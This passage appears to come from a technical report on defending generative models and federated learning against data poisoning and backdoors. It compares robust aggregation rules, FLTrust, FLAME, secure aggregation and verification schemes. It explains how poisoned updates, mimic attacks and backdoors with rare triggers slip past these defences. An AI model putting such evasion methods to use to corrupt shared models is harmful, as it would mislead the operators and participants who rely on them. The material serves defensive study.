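A bias that appears on ordinary requests has one weakness, which is that ordinary requests reveal it. A developer can generate many pictures of each kind of object and look for features that should not be there. If a logo appears in a share $p$ of the pictures, the chance that $n$ pictures all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the training set put the logo on 8.5% of backpacks. At that rate, fifty test pictures of backpacks would include at least one with the logo about 99% of the time.

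It is hard to decide what to test and to recognise what is wrong. Fifty pictures for each of 10,000 kinds of object would come to 500,000, too many for people to inspect. A program can check them for known brands, but an invented logo may look like harmless decoration. Changes in people's age, sex or clothing are even harder to detect, because each picture is plausible and only the proportions are wrong.

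Comparing the new model with an earlier, trusted version makes such changes easier to see. The developer could use a vision-language model to describe the pictures from both versions and count how often each feature appears. With 1,000 features and a 1% significance threshold, about ten would look suspicious by chance even if nothing had changed, so the developer would need to retest any suspicious features with new pictures.

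Biases triggered by pairs of words require even more testing, since 1,000 common words make 499,500 pairs. But the developer may not have to test every pair. The female-professor bias that Naseh and colleagues planted also affected prompts with only one of its two trigger words, so testing single words could have revealed it.

After finding a bias, the developer still has to remove it. The Nightshade experiments showed that further training on clean data may not be enough. A developer who has kept provenance records and an older copy of the model can delete the responsible accounts' uploads and retrain from that copy.

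## How robust aggregation limits false updates

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of the clients' updates with a formula that limits how far a minority of false updates can move the shared model. The common formulas all prevent a single huge update from controlling the result. They cannot remove all of the attackers' influence, and when honest clients have very different data, they can also exclude honest clients' updates.

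### One update can move the average anywhere

Suppose that ten clients each send an update for a single parameter. Nine of them are honest and send 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, which average exactly 1.00. The tenth sends −50. The plain average is

$$\frac{9.00 - 50}{10} = -4.1$$

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, and about four times as far as it should have moved in the right one. If the tenth client had sent −500, the average would have been −49.1. By choosing the number, the attacker can produce any average, which is how model replacement works.

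### Clipping, medians and Krum

Norm clipping applies the clipping described earlier to whole updates instead of single samples' gradients, with a limit $M$ on each update's length:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With $M = 1.5$, the −50 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75. Clipping limits the size of each client's update but not its direction. $M$ is also hard to choose, because a low value slows learning from honest clients and a high value lets attackers shift the average further.

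The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately, sorts the clients' values and uses the middle one. With ten values, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth, here 0.95 and 1.00, which gives 0.975. The median would still be 0.975 if the attacker had sent minus five million.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, but it discards the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest and averages the rest:

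$$\frac{1}{n-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} x_{(i)}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest value. If the server discards one value at each end, −50 and 1.20 disappear, and the other eight average 0.975.

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert v - \Delta_k \rVert$$

The plain average minimises the total squared distance, so a remote update pulls it strongly. The geometric median uses unsquared distances, so a remote update pulls it no harder than a near one. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For many parameters, it has no exact formula, so the server approximates it in several passes. RFA is one version of this method and also appeared in the DataStealing experiments.

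Krum selects the update with the lowest score and discards the others. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the assumed number of malicious ones. In the example, with $f = 1$, the updates 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 tie at 0.11, while −50 scores more than 18,000. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of the honest clients' work.

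The table gives the limits and costs that *SoK* lists for these rules, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Rule | Malicious clients it tolerates | Out of 100 clients | Server's work per round grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Fewer than half | 49 | $dn$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half | 49 | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | Fewer than half | 49 | $dn \log n$ |
| Geometric median | Fewer than half | 49 | $dn$ for each pass |
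| Krum | $2f + 2 < n$ | 48 | $dn^2$ |

Krum requires more computation because it compares every pair of updates. Five studios make only ten pairs, but 100 headsets make 4,950, and each comparison covers every parameter. Krum's condition on the number of malicious clients matters more in small groups. With four clients, as in Jin and Li's medical-image experiments, it allows no malicious clients.

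*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) distinguishes Krum and Multi-Krum from other defences because they require the server to know the maximum number of malicious clients in advance. But the trimmed mean has much the same weakness, since the server has to decide how many values to discard. Mozaffari and colleagues group it with Multi-Krum for this reason, and note that the number is hard to estimate.

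### Three false updates inside the honest range

Now suppose the client that sent −50 leaves and three malicious clients join, each sending 0.81. The lowest honest update is 0.80, so the false updates lie just inside the honest range. The honest average is still 1.00.

| Rule | Nine honest clients and one at −50 | Nine honest clients and three at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −4.10 | 0.953 |
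| Norm clipping, limit 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.953 |
| Median | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| Trimmed mean (one, then three discarded at each end) | 0.975 | 0.927 |
| Krum | 0.95, 1.00 or 1.05 | 0.85 |

Every rule now gives a result that is too low. Clipping changes nothing here, so it gives the same result as the plain average, and these two come closest to the right answer. The median moves down because three more values lie below the middle. The trimmed mean discards the honest 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20 but keeps one of the false updates. Krum has the largest error, even though it selects an honest client's update, 0.85. That update gets the best score because the cluster at 0.81 gives it so many close neighbours.

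An error of 0.07 or 0.15 might not matter in one round, but in the small-shift attacks described earlier, the malicious clients push the update in the same direction round after round.

### What the guarantees promise

The mathematical guarantees behind these rules limit the error but do not reduce it to zero. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, state the limit in a form that covers most of the rules above. Let $S$ be the set of $n - f$ honest clients and $\bar{x}_S$ the average of their updates. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, whatever the other $f$ clients send,

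$$\lVert F(x_1, \ldots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

The sum on the right, divided by the number of honest clients, is the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the same update, the rule must return exactly that update. The more the honest updates differ, the larger the error the guarantee allows.

Allouah and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. In the example with three malicious clients among twelve, this bound is $3/6 = 0.5$. The honest updates have a variance of 0.0167, and no rule can guarantee an error below $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.0167}$, or about 0.09, for honest updates with this variance.

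A rule that "tolerates" nearly half the clients keeps the error finite, but the error can still be several times the spread of the honest updates. By the same formula, the lowest possible coefficient is 0.125 when 10 of 100 clients are malicious, 2 when 40 are, and 24.5 when 49 are. When few clients are malicious, the trimmed mean's coefficient is close to the lowest possible, but the coefficients for Krum and the two medians stay near 1, ignoring constant factors, even with a single malicious client.

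To get from one round to a trained model, Allouah and colleagues bound the gradient of the honest clients' average loss $L_H$ after $T$ steps:

$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

A gradient of zero would mean that small changes to the model no longer reduce the honest clients' loss. The constant $C$ depends on the starting model and the loss function, and $G^2$ is an upper bound on how much the honest clients' gradients differ. More training shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

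The proof assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that the loss changes smoothly, and that every honest client uses all its data at every step. Real clients usually train on small random batches. Allouah and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case, but it holds only on average.

A small gradient does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes the honest clients' average loss. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), whose theory underlies much of this work, deliberately studies only overall accuracy and describes backdoors as an open problem.

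A limited error can also reverse a training step. Late in training, the honest updates for a parameter might average only 0.02. If false updates shift the result by −0.05, the parameter moves by −0.03, away from the value that suits the honest clients. Most rules limit the distance between their result and the honest average, but do not ensure that both point in the same direction. *Inner product manipulation*, one of the attacks in *SoK*, exploits this.

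### When honest clients look like attackers

Suppose ten studios train a shared generator, and for one parameter eight of them send 0 and two send 1. If the two are attackers, the honest average is 0. But the two might be honest studios that draw in a cartoon style, while two of the other eight are attackers who copy the majority. The honest average would then be $2/8 = 0.25$. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so an aggregation rule that uses only these numbers must return the same value. Returning 0.125 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is still off by 0.125 in either case.

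Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious and $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ, then for some training tasks every method leaves an expected squared gradient of at least

$$\text{constant} \times \delta\,\zeta^2$$

No amount of training or computing power can remove this error, because the server lacks the information to tell an unusual honest client from an attacker.

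Karimireddy and colleagues also explain that false updates become easier to spot if one model can fit every honest client's data at once, because the honest updates then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds. They say that large neural networks usually meet this condition, but studios with different styles could easily break it. If one studio captions realistic buildings "house" and another uses the same caption for cartoon ones, no single model is best for both. Adding the studio's name or style to each caption might help, because the model could then learn both without a conflict, but Karimireddy and colleagues did not test this.

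Differences between clients can make robust rules fail even when nobody is attacking. In an example by Karimireddy and colleagues, almost equal numbers of clients send +1 and −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1, depending on which group has one more member.

The same problem appeared when 20 honest clients trained a classifier of handwritten digits. The clients' data differed, and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. The models trained with the three robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. They scored 80–90% only because those digits also made up most of the test pictures.

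The *mimic* attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, exploits this by having all the malicious clients copy one honest client, so no test of a single update can expose them. The copies give that client's data too much weight. When five of 25 clients did this and the honest clients' data differed from one another's, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median, but only to 92.7% with plain averaging.

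### The cost to an unusual studio

A studio with an unusual style can suffer even if the shared model works well for everyone else. Suppose nine studios send an update of 0 for a parameter that matters only to paper-cut artwork, and the tenth, which specialises in it, sends 1 in every round. Plain averaging moves the parameter by 0.1 per round, so the model slowly learns the style. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0, so the tenth studio contributes computing time but receives a model that never learns its style.

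The coordinate-wise median can do even more damage if each of the ten studios has its own speciality. Nine studios then send 0 for the parameters that each speciality depends on, so the median is 0 and the model learns none of the specialities.

Norm clipping works better for the unusual studio, whose update counts in full if the limit is 1 or more. But an attacker who sends an update of 1 in every round has the same influence, and by the argument above, a server that receives only the updates cannot accept the studio's and reject the attacker's.

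Overall quality scores can hide this harm, because the excluded studio's artwork makes up a small part of the test. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found that only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients. A group of studios that adopts a robust rule could check for this harm by testing the model separately on each member's material.

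### Momentum, bucketing and mixing

Three techniques make honest updates more alike before the server applies a rule. With momentum, each client sends a running average $m_k$ of its gradients $g_k$ instead of the latest one:

$$m_k \leftarrow \beta\, m_k + (1-\beta)\, g_k$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random variation between batches partly cancels, leaving less noise that could hide a small false shift. Lasting differences between studios remain, so a cartoon studio's updates are no more similar to a realistic studio's than before. Momentum also works better for studios that train in every round than for headsets that the server selects once a month, because a headset's earlier gradients come from a much older model.

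Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, reduces the differences between clients. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of $s$, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. In the example with +1 and −1, about half of the random pairs average 0, so the median is usually 0. On average, bucketing divides the variance between honest updates by $s$. However, one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole group. With 20 clients in pairs, two malicious clients could corrupt two of the ten averages, so the malicious share of the inputs would double from 10% to 20%.

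With groups of two, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy in the test without attackers rose from 80.4% to 95.6%, and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum still reached only 53.2%.

The best robust rule in these experiments was centred clipping, which starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result, and clips each update's distance from it:

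$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_k - v \rVert}\right)$$

In the first ten-client example, with $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, centred clipping counts the −50 as 0.5 and gives 0.95, compared with 0.75 under ordinary clipping. Even without bucketing, centred clipping scored 98.8% without attackers and 91.5% under the mimic attack. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. However, their guarantee without bucketing applies only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and the server has to choose $\tau$.

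In nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. This avoids the random groups and takes about as much computation as Krum.

Allouah and colleagues compared mixing with bucketing on handwritten digits. Four of 17 clients were malicious, and the honest clients had data extremely different from one another's. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

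| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, but the models were still at least 19 percentage points less accurate than those trained without attackers. The figures are also optimistic, because each is the highest accuracy the model reached during training, and a server could stop at that point only if it had trustworthy test data.

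Bucketing did worse here than in its designers' experiments and even lowered the geometric median's worst-case result. One likely reason is the share of attackers, since four malicious clients among 17 can spoil four of the nine groups, which is almost half. Allouah and colleagues also blame the random grouping, which works on average but sometimes produces a bad combination.

Their theory does not fully explain why mixing did so well. They prove that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

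$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

With one malicious client in 100, this lowers a coefficient of 1 to about 0.16. With four in 17, the limit is about $2.5(\kappa+1)$, which is higher than the original coefficient, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement in that experiment.

With either bucketing or mixing, the lone paper-cut studio still has no effect on the median. If the ten studios form pairs, four pairs average 0 and one averages 0.5, so the median is 0. Mixing with $f = 1$ reduces the studio's update to 0.11 and leaves the other nine at 0, so the median is again 0. Centred clipping with $v = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$ gives 0.05, which keeps half of the studio's influence.

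### Recent tests against stronger attacks

Most recent benchmarks of these rules use small image classifiers, so the DataStealing experiments are closer to the generators that virtual worlds need. *SoK* covers the most combinations, with 15 attacks and 17 defences. It uses LeNet-5, a very small network, trained on handwritten digits, and ResNet-18, a larger one, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Some attacks search for the most harmful update that a particular rule will accept.

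The next table gives averages over several attacks. The first two result columns show accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients sent false updates and every client sent one gradient per round. Without attacks, accuracy averaged 74.7% with similar data across clients and 63.0% with differing data. The last column shows how often attacks that start from poisoned data succeeded on handwritten digits.

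| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data | Success of poisoned-data attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4% | 51.1% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping | 65.8% | 63.5% | 75.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6% | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Geometric median | 66.7% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 29.1% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 41.1% | 24.2% | 81.2% |

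Clipping preserved accuracy well when clients' data differed, but it did almost nothing against poisoned data, probably because updates computed from poisoned data are often of ordinary size. Krum blocked most poisoned-data attacks but did worse than plain averaging against false updates when clients' data differed. An operator who wants to prevent both kinds of attack therefore can't choose a rule from one test.

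Bucketing gave the worst result in every column, although its designers had found that it helped Krum. Grouping clients reduces the number of malicious ones that Krum can tolerate, from eight to three when 20 clients form pairs. This might explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models and attacks.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) reports better results for Krum. With 40% of the clients malicious, Krum and the paper's own method were the only rules that kept accuracy high on the harder tasks while greatly reducing the success of backdoors. However, Krum required the operator to supply a setting, and an operator who didn't know the number of attackers might choose it badly.

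Khan and colleagues show how much such results depend on the test. They tested the trimmed mean against an attack designed for that rule, with 20% of clients malicious. When clients trained for several steps before sending an update, the attack reduced accuracy by less than 1% on handwritten digits but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. About 30% of the papers they surveyed relied on the handwritten digits.

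The attack was also stronger in their tests when clients' data differed more. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 86–88% without an attack. Under attack, it was 80% when clients' data differed moderately and 59% when they differed strongly. Another attack, which recalculated its direction from the honest updates in each round, reduced accuracy to 51% when the data differed strongly. These tests assumed that the attacker knew the server's rule and usually every honest client's update, so they show how the rule performs in the worst case rather than against a typical attacker.

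About 40% of the surveyed papers tested their defences only with simple attacks, such as sending random numbers or reversing the sign of an update. Khan and colleagues consider these too weak. In the *SoK* benchmark, however, random updates did as much damage on CIFAR-10, on average, as any of the more advanced attacks. The average covers many defences, including some that a crude attack breaks easily, so it is a poor guide to how a particular rule would do against an attack designed for it. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing robust rules, makes tougher tests easier to run by including versions of two standard attacks that adjust their strength automatically.

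On a very large system, robust aggregation may add little protection for overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues trained a text-prediction model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with more than 300,000 users as clients and 50 taking part in each round. When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack did serious damage under plain averaging. When less than 2% were malicious, it had no effect, and the researchers saw little reason for concern below 5%. An attacker would have to hijack about 6,000 devices or accounts to reach even 2%.

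That test did not include backdoors, which can succeed with far fewer malicious clients, as in the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Norm clipping would have shrunk the enlarged updates in that attack with little extra computation on the server. It also handles each update separately, whereas Krum and the medians compare clients' updates, which the server can't do if secure aggregation hides them.

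## Checking participants when their data and updates are hidden

A server that has only the clients' updates cannot tell an unusual honest client from an attacker. Stronger checks therefore require extra information, such as a few examples the operator trusts. Most of these checks also require each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides.

### A small set of trusted examples

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small, clean dataset of its own, by default 100 examples. In every round the server trains on it as a client would and obtains its own update, $g_0$. It then computes the cosine of the angle between $g_0$ and each client's update $g_i$:

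$$c_i = \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server ignores updates with a negative cosine, rescales the others to the length of its own update, and averages them with their cosines as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

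Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is (1, 0). One studio sends (0.8, 0.6) and gets a weight of 0.8. Another sends (3, 4), which the server shrinks to (0.6, 0.8) and gives a weight of 0.6. An attacker sends (−50, 0), which gets no weight and so has no effect. The weighted average is (0.71, 0.69).

But an attacker who sent (0.8, −0.6) would get the same weight as the first studio, because the trusted examples contain no information about the second parameter. The paper-cut studio from the previous section, whose update might be (0, 1), would get no weight.

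FLTrust did well in tests on classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 18% without an attack and 20% under an attack that Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust. A scaled-up backdoor worked 2% of the time, compared with 100% under plain averaging. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, the models stayed accurate with 40% malicious clients on all six datasets and with more than 60% on one, which rules that rely on an honest majority cannot achieve. The clients' updates still improved accuracy, since a digit classifier trained on the 100 trusted examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% under FLTrust.

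The results depended on how well the trusted examples represented the clients' data. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the trusted CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class, with these results:

| Share of trusted pictures from one class | Error, no attack | Error, attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

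With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. In the last row, the defence ruined the model even though there was no attacker.

A balanced set of 100 pictures contains ten of each CIFAR-10 class. A text-to-image generator has to draw thousands of kinds of object, so most would be missing from a set that small. A platform could license a few thousand assets instead, but none of these experiments tested how many a generator would need. The mathematical guarantee holds for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the clients' data and that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

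### Clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, avoid the need for trusted data by combining three weaker defences against backdoors. The server first compares the directions of all the updates and looks for one cluster that contains more than half of the clients. It rejects everyone outside that cluster. Next it clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the rejected ones. Finally, it averages them and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

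$$\sigma = \lambda S$$

Clustering and clipping reduce the amount of noise needed to remove a backdoor. In a test on a network intrusion detector, 40 of 100 clients were malicious. Used alone, noise strong enough to remove the backdoor completely lowered accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth as much noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME cut the success of one disguised backdoor attack from 82% to zero without reducing accuracy. Another attack used unusual pictures that honest clients rarely have. FLAME cut its success from 43% to 4%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 84% to 79%.

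FLAME fails once half the clients are malicious, because the largest cluster may then be the attackers'. It also rejects many honest clients. Only 24% of the updates that the clustering step rejected on CIFAR-10 came from attackers, and only 22% on the word-prediction task. Nguyen and colleagues accept these errors because they judge the method by the finished model, which stayed accurate. A studio might object, however, if the server repeatedly discarded its updates.

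Nguyen and colleagues also use differential privacy to prove that the noise removes backdoors, but only for linear models, and the settings they used make the guarantee too weak to be useful. For the image classifier, $\varepsilon$ was 3,705. By the formula given earlier for centralised training, even one poisoned sample could multiply the chance of an outcome by $e^{3705}$, a number with more than 1,600 digits. The evidence for FLAME therefore comes from its experiments.

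Those results may not carry over to large generators. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and the classifier's 2.7 million parameters, the noise vector is about $0.001 \times \sqrt{2{,}700{,}000} \approx 1.6$ times as long as a typical update. With a billion parameters, it would be about 32 times as long. An operator would have to lower $\lambda$, which might leave the backdoor in place. DataStealing had already reported that clipping and noise undermined the training of its federated diffusion models.

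### Making test data from the shared model

Clean data that resemble the clients' own are hard to get because federated learning is meant to keep the clients' data private. *GuardFed* (2025) says that collecting enough clean data is often infeasible and generates artificial records instead, though only for tabular data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) uses artificial pictures or pictures from another source. Such substitutes can be incomplete. The paper's artificial set of letters, for example, has each letter in only one case, while the clients' data include many letters in both upper and lower case.

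The server can also build test data from the models the clients send. In *FedFG* (2026), each client trains a small generator along with its classifier. The server averages the generators, uses the averaged generator to make artificial examples of each class, and tests every client's classifier on them. It flags clients whose results lie too far from the median. But malicious clients also contribute to the averaged generator, so an attacker who corrupted it could influence the test.

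*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, a method meant to avoid this problem. During the first rounds, the server groups similar updates and combines only those in the largest group, assuming that most clients are honest. It saves the resulting series of models, then constructs artificial examples that would produce similar changes if a model were trained on them. Malicious clients' models should have a higher loss on these examples than honest clients' models.

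One version flags every client whose loss is at or above the median, so in a single round it flags about half the clients even if all are honest. The other version groups the losses and looks for outliers, which suits a small number of studios better. Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL outperformed ten other defences against eleven attacks, but they evaluated it only on classifiers. An attacker who dominated the first rounds could also shape the test data.

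A server can check clients' models without knowing the correct answers. *FedDebug* (2023) feeds the same randomly generated inputs to every client's model and looks for one that behaves differently from the rest. This might also work for image generators. If five studios fine-tuned the same diffusion model, the server could give all five versions the same starting noise and the prompt "a hiker with a backpack", then compare the pictures. A logo in one studio's picture would be easier to notice than a small difference among millions of parameters. But a legitimate house style would stand out too, and the server would have to guess a prompt that makes the logo appear.

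Attackers can also make poisoned local data look normal. In *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce vague, noisy versions of a client's own pictures. These images damage the shared classifier but keep many of the originals' statistical properties. Their defence examines each client's models over several rounds, because the generator's output is more consistent than real data. Like momentum, this defence works better for studios that take part in every round than for headsets that rarely take part.

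### What secure aggregation hides

All of these methods inspect individual updates or models. Secure aggregation prevents this by having clients add random masks that cancel in the sum.

Suppose three clients want to send 0.9, 1.1 and −50. The first two agree on the number 37, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The second and third agree on 12, and the first and third on −80, in the same way. The server receives

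$$0.9 + 37 - 80 = -42.1, \qquad 1.1 - 37 + 12 = -23.9, \qquad -50 - 12 + 80 = 18$$

These add up to −48, the correct total. The server can detect that the total is wrong for honest participants, but the attacker's masked number looks the least suspicious of the three. If the attacker had sent 0.8 instead of −50, the server would have detected nothing.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) identifies the masking of updates as a major obstacle to defending against malicious clients and proposes what it describes as the first single-server system to combine masking with such a defence. It reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary federated learning and analyses the trade-offs among the number of clients, the number who drop out and the strength of the privacy protection.

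A simple compromise is to mask updates within small groups, so that the server sees only each group's sum and can take the median of the sums. Like bucketing, this lets one malicious client corrupt its whole group's sum. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms random groups of ten, about two-thirds of the groups will contain at least one attacker. Smaller groups would leave more of the sums clean but would hide each client less well.

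### Proofs, second servers and trusted hardware

A client can prove that its hidden update is within a size limit without revealing the update. It sends the masked update together with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic argument that convinces the server that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. The statement here is

$$\lVert \Delta_k \rVert \le M$$

The proof must also show that $\Delta_k$ is the same update that went into the sum. With a limit of 1.5, the client trying to send −50 could not produce a valid proof, so the server would leave out its update.

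A proof that an update's norm is within a set limit gives a server the benefit of norm clipping without access to the update, which is enough to stop the simplest form of model replacement. Like clipping, it does little against poisoned data, because the resulting updates often have ordinary norms and their proofs would be valid. The client's device also has to do extra computation for every parameter, which is harder for a headset than for a studio's computers.

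Two servers can run more thorough checks. In the private version of FLAME, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to it. An update of 0.9 might become 37.4 and −36.5. The client sends one part to each server, and neither part reveals anything by itself. The servers then use a cryptographic protocol to jointly compute the distances, the clusters and the clipped average.

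Nguyen and colleagues found that one round with 100 clients and their largest model, a word predictor with about 20 million parameters, took 22,082 seconds, or about six hours, of server time. They used two powerful machines connected by a fast local network. A hundred rounds would take about 26 days. They consider the delay acceptable because phones are often offline anyway. But a generator with a billion parameters is 50 times as large, and if the time grew in proportion, each round would take almost 13 days. Five studios training a shared adapter would need far fewer comparisons, each much smaller.

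Privacy also depends on the two servers never pooling what they receive. A virtual-world platform therefore needs a second organisation that participants trust not to pool data with it, since two servers run by the same company would offer little protection.

Trusted hardware replaces much of this cryptography with a protected area of a chip. The chip signs a statement about which program is running there, and outsiders can check the signature. A server could decrypt the updates only inside this area, run any of the checks above at close to normal speed, and release only the combined model. Participants then have to trust the chip's maker and rely on nobody finding a flaw in the design.

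The protected area can also be on the client's side, where it shows that a headset ran the prescribed training program. FedDetect needs this kind of assurance because it relies on clients to report their true losses. The signature does not verify the training data, which the headset's owner can still poison.

### Training without a central server

In peer-to-peer training, each participant sends its model to a few neighbours and combines what it receives from them. Participants don't have to trust a central server, but nobody sees all the updates, so each participant has to defend itself with less information than a server would have.

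Attackers who are a minority of the whole network can still be a majority among the models that one participant combines. Suppose 30% of the participants are malicious and each honest one combines its own model with those of four randomly chosen neighbours. For about 8% of honest participants, at least three of the four neighbours will be malicious, which is enough to control the median of the five models. Those participants then pass the damage on to their own neighbours.

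In *CACTUS*, Feng and Stiller (2026) tested a backdoor attack on such networks using speech, text, image and tabular data. The attack's triggers are meaningful features rather than artificial patches, and the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. With 30% of participants malicious, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time on a dataset of spoken commands, averaged over nine aggregation rules. The success rate varied with how participants were connected and rose with the malicious share. Because the figure is an average, some of the nine rules may have defended well. The speech task was recognising commands, which is closer to controlling a virtual world by voice than to generating avatars' voices.

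### Training over the open internet

Some projects let strangers contribute computing power to train a shared model, usually for payment. The participants do not supply private data. The organisers assign the work, so someone else can repeat part of it and compare the results.

If a checker repeats a random share $q$ of the work, the chance of catching a participant who falsifies $k$ pieces is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

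With $q = 5\%$, spot checks catch a cheat who falsifies 50 pieces about 92% of the time, but one who falsifies a single piece only 5% of the time. They are therefore better at deterring people who want payment without doing the work than at stopping an attacker who needs only a few false contributions. They also help little in ordinary federated learning, because a checker cannot repeat a computation on data that never leave the client.

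Prime Intellect used checks of this kind for INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters that it released in 2025. Outside participants ran the model to produce answers to mathematics and programming problems, and separate training machines computed the updates from those answers. Participants had to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with their answers. Checkers could confirm that the answers came from the right version of the model by recomputing these values, which took less time than generating the text. This makes it hard for participants to insert answers of their own, but it doesn't verify any updates, because the participants sent none.

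Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain network, accepts updates from strangers. In a 2025 run that trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, its checkers measured the model's loss on sample text before and after adding a participant's update:

$$\text{score}_k = L(\theta) - L(\theta + \eta\,\Delta_k)$$

A useful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score, which affects the participant's payment. The checkers also tested whether participants had trained on the text assigned to them, to prevent several participants from submitting copies of the same work.

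The score catches random or damaging updates. It would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, because an update can improve the model on ordinary text while planting the backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the sample text, the backdoor doesn't affect the score.

Neither run trained a model to generate images, 3D objects or avatars. A studio could adapt a language model from such a run to write dialogue or scripts, but the checks would cover only the original training.

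### What a blockchain can record

Metaverse research often proposes a blockchain as a source of trust. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in common. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, \text{record}_i)$$

Changing an old record would change its hash and every later hash, so the other computers would notice. If clients sign their updates and the ledger stores the hashes, nobody can later deny sending an update or replace it without detection.

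The ledger can't show whether an update was honest, since a poisoned update with a valid signature gets the same permanent record as any other. In the Templar run, checkers measured loss to judge an update's quality, and the blockchain recorded scores and paid participants. Storing whole updates on a public ledger would also undo the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, since anyone could try to reconstruct private data from them.

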